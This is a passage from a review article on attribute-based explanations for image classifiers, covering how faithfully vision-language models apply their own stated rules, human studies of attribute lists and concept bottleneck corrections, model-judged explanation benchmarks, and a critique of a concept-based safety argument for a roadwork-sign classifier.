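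Misjudging the amount of colour does not fully explain why models violate their own thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured share closely when asked. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that 15 to 25% of an apple was red, described the apple as mostly white and set the threshold at 30%, but still answered "red". The other three models tended to overestimate the coloured share, so some of their violations may be measurement errors.

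The stated rules weren't stable either. As the coloured share rose from 0% to 100%, Qwen3.5-9B's average stated threshold for objects in their usual colour rose from 30% to over 60%. All five models showed some such drift, which disappeared when they had to state the rule before receiving the image. A rule written with the image in view is therefore partly a description of that image. Claude Opus 4.6 stated thresholds of 30%, 65% and 75% for the same apple, depending on when it had to state the rule.

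The comparison with people is less clear than the paper's title, "Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't", suggests. The 173 participants named an average threshold of 60% if asked at the start and 52% if asked at the end, but they switched to the colour at about 33% and 26% respectively. On half-coloured drawings, they followed their stated rule only about 30% of the time. Nemitz and colleagues reply that people overestimate coloured areas, and that participants were over 80% consistent with the thresholds they actually used. But the overestimate they cite is 10 to 20%, which doesn't obviously explain a gap of more than 25 points, and it is easier to be consistent with a threshold fitted to your answers than with one you stated.

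The firmer difference between people and models is that people treated apples and shapes alike. For drawings with similar amounts of ink and colour, the models followed their own rules less often on objects in their usual colour than on shapes. The gap was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the others. Newer models may do better still, but GPT-5's result shows that a large model can state a clear criterion for "red" and apply a different one.

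### Visible attributes and typical ones

This error damages an explanation most when the model reports what a class usually looks like instead of what the image shows. Frank and Allaway (2025) tested for this in *VISaGE* with photographs of exceptions, such as a lioness, which has no mane, or a cat with three legs. Their dataset has 1,601 such images and as many typical ones. For each image, a model had to answer a question like "Does this lion have a mane?" The right answer is "yes" for the typical image and "no" for the exception.

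Seven of the eleven models were less accurate on the exceptions, and four were more accurate. The table lists the balanced accuracy of five of the eleven.

| Model | Typical images | Exceptions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.9% | 53.3% | 72.1% |
| InternVL3 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.3% | 70.6% | 77.0% |
| Molmo | 71.9% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 57.8% | 78.8% | 68.3% |

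Frank and Allaway suggest that the four models that did better on exceptions treat the question as a hint that something about the animal is unusual. A simpler explanation is that these models answer "no" more readily. They were also the four that most often wrongly answered "no" to the general question "Do lions have manes?" when the image was typical. Similarly, a tendency to answer "yes" would look like a reliance on typical attributes. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward either tendency, lies between 68% and 80% for all eleven models. They therefore detect many exceptions but make too many mistakes for a user to trust any single statement such as "has a mane".

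Replacing "lion" with "lioness" in the question raised accuracy on the exceptions by at most about six points and lowered it slightly for two models. Conversely, when shown a picture of an exception, models often gave the wrong answer about the class in general. InternVL3 answered 91.8% of general questions correctly with a typical image and 44.2% with an image of an exception. All eleven models are small (2 to 12 billion parameters), so larger ones may separate the two kinds of question better.

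Greyscale photographs provide a test in which an object's class can suggest a colour that the image cannot show. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that three models, when asked for the visible colour of objects from 708 classes in such photographs, gave the expected answer, "gray", in only 23%, 15% and 17% of cases. Some of their other answers may have been reasonable descriptions of the photograph rather than the object's typical colour, such as "black" for a dark object or "white" for a pale one, but these would still have counted as wrong. When asked directly for the typical colour, the third model gave it in just 4% of cases, although it identified the object in 61%. Its wrong answers about the visible colour may therefore have more to do with how it words its answers than with what it has learned about the objects.

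## What people can do with attribute explanations: judging them, correcting them and arguing for safety

Anyone looking at a photograph of a lion can see whether "has a mane" is true of it, but not whether a classifier's answer depended on the mane. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it a convincing reason for the answer, but it can be plausible without being faithful.

Suppose two networks receive the same photograph of an 80 sign and both return "speed limit 80: round, red border, 8, 0". The first computes the class from these four attributes and needs all of them. The second is a greyscale network like Sermanet and LeCun's with an attribute output attached, so its class output doesn't use colour. A reader who has only the photograph, the class and the list sees the same information in both cases, so even an expert in road signs could not tell that only the first explanation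 is faithful. To tell them apart, someone would have to repaint the border in a different colour of equal brightness and run both networks again.

A faithful explanation can also look worse than an unfaithful one. Some of the sign networks described earlier relied on a small coloured rectangle pasted beside the sign. A faithful attribute list for one of these networks would read "green rectangle on the left", which most readers would find less convincing than "round, red border, 8, 0".

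### How many attributes people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can use attribute lists. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 attributes, and the fourth received example images of each class instead.

Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes. Participants in the first three groups ticked the attributes they could find, and the interface turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct ticks would give the network's answer the highest score, so a person who recognised every attribute could be right every time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the attribute groups,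 the third column of the table shows how often the participants' ticks gave the network's answer the highest score.

| Explanation | Present attributes recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

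The best attribute group scored 4.8 points higher than the group with example images. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

In the second part, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes after seeing how many of the network's answers each could account for. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations with more than 32 attributes are much less useful in practice. The evidence for this limit is people's preferences and the decline in recognition. Nobody attempted the prediction task with more than 32 attributes, and accuracy on that task hardly changed between 8 and 32.

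A German sign has about five attributes, so a list of them is well below the limit. Someone who also wanted to check that the network was right to leave out the others would have to go through all 43 attributes in Heidemann and colleagues' table.

### Guessing which attributes a network uses

People can predict a network's answer without knowing what it depended on. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports a study in which people were asked directly what a network relied on. The researchers generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs, and also correlated the animals' colour and block shape with the class. After training a network, they changed one property at a time to find out what it relied on. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its answers, changing the colour 7.1% and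 the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The study had 240 participants, who judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Sixt and colleagues discarded 48 responses that suggested carelessness or a misunderstanding of the task. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct; guessing would score 50%.

| What participants saw | People | All five attributes | Colour | Background |
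|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the network's score | 71 | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Images altered step by step to change the score | 62 | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Participants did worse than guessing with the concepts, but the concepts had no names. Participants saw only highlighted regions, which can't separate an animal's colour from its shape because both occupy the same region. The result is therefore weak evidence about named attributes. The first row is more useful because it gives a baseline that an attribute list should beat. People got 81% right with no explanation, using only a grid of 50 images and the network's scores.

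The altered images helped people discover that colour mattered, though the images' overall advantage over the grid was not significant. They also misled some people about the background, which changed slightly along with the other properties. Unintended changes in an edited image can mislead people as well as distort automatic tests.

People's sense of having understood is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict a simulated classifier's answers about curves. Each curve had a highlighted stretch, which overlapped the stretch the classifier used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were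 fully correct. Some people predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The study tested highlighted curves rather than attribute lists, but users of either kind of explanation normally cannot know whether it is correct.

### What happens when people correct attributes

Concept bottleneck models let users change an attribute and recompute the class. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether this helps people make better decisions. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart in CUB photographs. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help. The model used six attributes, such as "striped chest", and the researchers chose the items so that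 it was right on eight of the ten.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and attributes, with corrections allowed | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people with attributes did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Someone who always accepted that answer would have scored 80%. Attributes did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the attributes but could not change them classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

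The attributes participants changed were usually wrong ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong attributes and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of those who could make corrections never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, compared with 79% for the answer alone, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The exclusion may just have selected more careful participants. Bogani and colleagues reply that it made no difference with the emails, but careful people may have had less to gain there because the email attributes were vaguer.

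For the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs in which all six attributes were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the problem of hidden parts in CUB's class-level labels.

Wrong attributes might make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, this tendency differed between people who could correct the attributes and people who could not (p = 0.042), but neither group showed a significant trend on its own. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, summarised by Baer and colleagues, in which deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at classifying birds, especially non-experts.

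Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs of skin lesions with help from a bottleneck model that was right on seven of the ten. The seven participants who corrected the model's attribute lists diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, and the five who made no corrections 78.0%, though the sample was too small to reveal a moderate effect. The corrections generally improved the accuracy of the attribute lists but not of the model's diagnoses.

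The experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they changed no attributes, which is more often than the model was right. They agreed with its first answer only 65.6% of the time when they did change some. Furby and colleagues think making corrections helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. It seems at least as likely that people made corrections because they already disagreed with the model.

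In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose attributes described the cards. Players who changed attributes agreed with the model more often (86.7% against 77.1%), but they did not choose significantly better moves. Players who could see the attributes but not change them played better than those who saw only the advice (one-sided p = 0.042), so the null result applies only to correcting attributes.

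These results are much weaker than the gains Koh and colleagues obtained by automatically replacing predicted attributes with annotated ones. Some researchers still use automatic tests as evidence about people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model that writes a caption for an image and computes the class from the caption. In what the paper calls a human intervention test, a program adds the top-ranked attribute of the correct class to the caption. Accuracy on the 20 most misclassified classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. The added words do affect the predicted class, but the program uses the correct class to choose them, and a person using the model would not know that class.

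### Explanations rated by other models

Studies with people are slow, so automatic ratings are an obvious alternative. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five from industry said that automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating generated text. One interviewee described the usual check on such judges: "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This is reasonable for ratings of plausibility, but it cannot validate ratings of faithfulness if the person, like the judge, has no evidence about the network.

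*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) presents a public ranking of bottleneck explanations built on this principle. The researchers first collected 2,700 human judgements. For each of 300 images of birds, everyday objects and scenes, three people judged each pair of explanations from three bottleneck methods. They saw the image, its true class, the predicted classes and up to five attributes per explanation, then chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. All three agreed on 31% of the 900 comparisons, and 12% had no majority.

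Five small multimodal models then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the five scores and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7, for example, give 0.75. The next table compares the resulting rankings with the human ones.

| Human judgements included | Agreement with the models | Expected from random rankings |
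|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Unanimous clear preferences | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The models' ratings clearly track human preferences, although these figures may be slightly too high because Karadag and colleagues tried several rating scales and ways of combining the models, then chose the best one using the same human judgements. The figures also apply only to the three methods in the human study, which did not include the caption bottleneck, the method that ranks first on birds and everyday objects. Three of the five people who made CBX-Bench also worked on the caption bottleneck, so an independent human check is more desirable.

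The judges' instructions define the criterion "Concept Faithfulness" by the question "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?", which is about plausibility. The judges receive the attributes and their weights but can't change the image, switch off an attribute or run the network again, so they would have to give the two explanations of the 80 sign the same score. A method could raise its score by listing the textbook attributes of whatever class it predicts.

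A high score supports the claim that people would probably prefer one explanation to another. A low score can help people notice attributes that are plainly missing from the image. Karadag and colleagues write that the ranking does not prove that the top explanation is fully faithful.

### A safety argument for a roadwork-sign classifier

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses attributes for a more demanding purpose, arguing that a system is safe. Its example is a car that drives itself on motorways and prompts the driver to take over when its classifier recognises a roadwork sign. Missed signs are the dangerous errors, because the prompt may then never come.

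The classifier is a concept bottleneck model trained on the German benchmark. It predicts 43 attributes, rounds each to 0 or 1, and computes the class from the rounded values. The attribute labels come from a class table. Costa de Araujo and colleagues fit the model into an existing template for safety arguments, a tree of claims with evidence attached. The top claim is that the classifier meets its safety requirements, and five other claims support it.

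| Claim | Evidence from the bottleneck | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is good enough | A list of attributes for every class | The design of the signs |
| The data are good enough | None in the paper's summary | – |
| The design suits the task | Only binary attributes reach the class output | The wiring, and attribute accuracy for what the values mean |
| The classifier performs well enough | Recall and precision for roadwork signs, and recall for four of their attributes | Class test results, and attribute accuracy alone for the four attributes |
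| The system handles problems in operation | Rules about which attributes can occur together | Attribute accuracy alone |

The first claim is supported, because "white triangle, red border, construction-site symbol" is a more precise specification than a folder of training images, and engineers can review it before anyone trains a network. The third claim is partly supported. The class must depend on the binary values, since only they reach the class output, but this structure does not guarantee that the value called "construction site" responds to the symbol.

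For the fourth claim, the class results favour an ordinary network. Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck averaged 97.3% accuracy, while an ordinary network with the same image-processing part averaged 99.1%. The bottleneck's recall for roadwork signs was also about two points lower on average, and even its best version missed one sign. The bottleneck is therefore worse at avoiding the dangerous error of missing a roadwork sign, and the case for using it depends on what the attributes add.

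Under the safety requirements, recall on roadwork signs must be high for four attributes: white, red border, triangle and construction-site symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues set no thresholds and do not report the four recall values. High values would add little anyway, because looking up the attributes of the predicted class would give recall on all four at least as high as the classifier's recall for roadwork signs.

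The main evidence about attributes is a count of how often the class and the complete attribute list were right.

| | All attributes right | At least one attribute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues call this pattern internal coherence and take it as support for tracing decisions back to attributes. They consider the 57 cases in the top right the most worrying. But a network that recognised the whole sign first and then filled in the attributes from the table would have no such cases. Its attribute list would be wrong exactly when its class was wrong, so it would be perfectly coherent. The zero is also unsurprising, because every class has its own row in the table and the class output only has to learn which row belongs to which class.

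The one roadwork sign that the best bottleneck misclassified illustrates the difficulty. The model reported a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, and classified the sign as "yield". Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the error to the missed symbol. But these attributes are exactly the table's row for "yield", so a network that mistook the whole sign for a yield sign would produce them too.

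They also propose measuring an error's severity by the number of wrong attributes. The missed roadwork sign has only one, the lowest possible for an error in the list, although it is the error the safety argument is meant to prevent. A badly degraded image of an ice warning, which the model took for "keep right", has seven.

The rules for operation would not have caught the missed sign either. They require one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three digits and three symbols. A white triangle with a red border satisfies them all. The reject option described earlier would also accept it, because the attributes fit the predicted class. The paper shows three misclassified signs, and the rules flag only one, a priority-road sign for which the model found no colour or shape. The ice warning passes because the model's attributes for it, "blue, round, arrow", are a valid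 description of a different sign.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated attributes threaten their method, which relies on the model learning each attribute properly. They could test whether it has learned the construction-site symbol by putting that symbol on signs of other shapes and colours, and by using roadwork signs with the symbol erased. If the attribute output were correct in both cases, this would show that it detects the symbol and, in a bottleneck like this one, would also be evidence that the class decision depends on the symbol.
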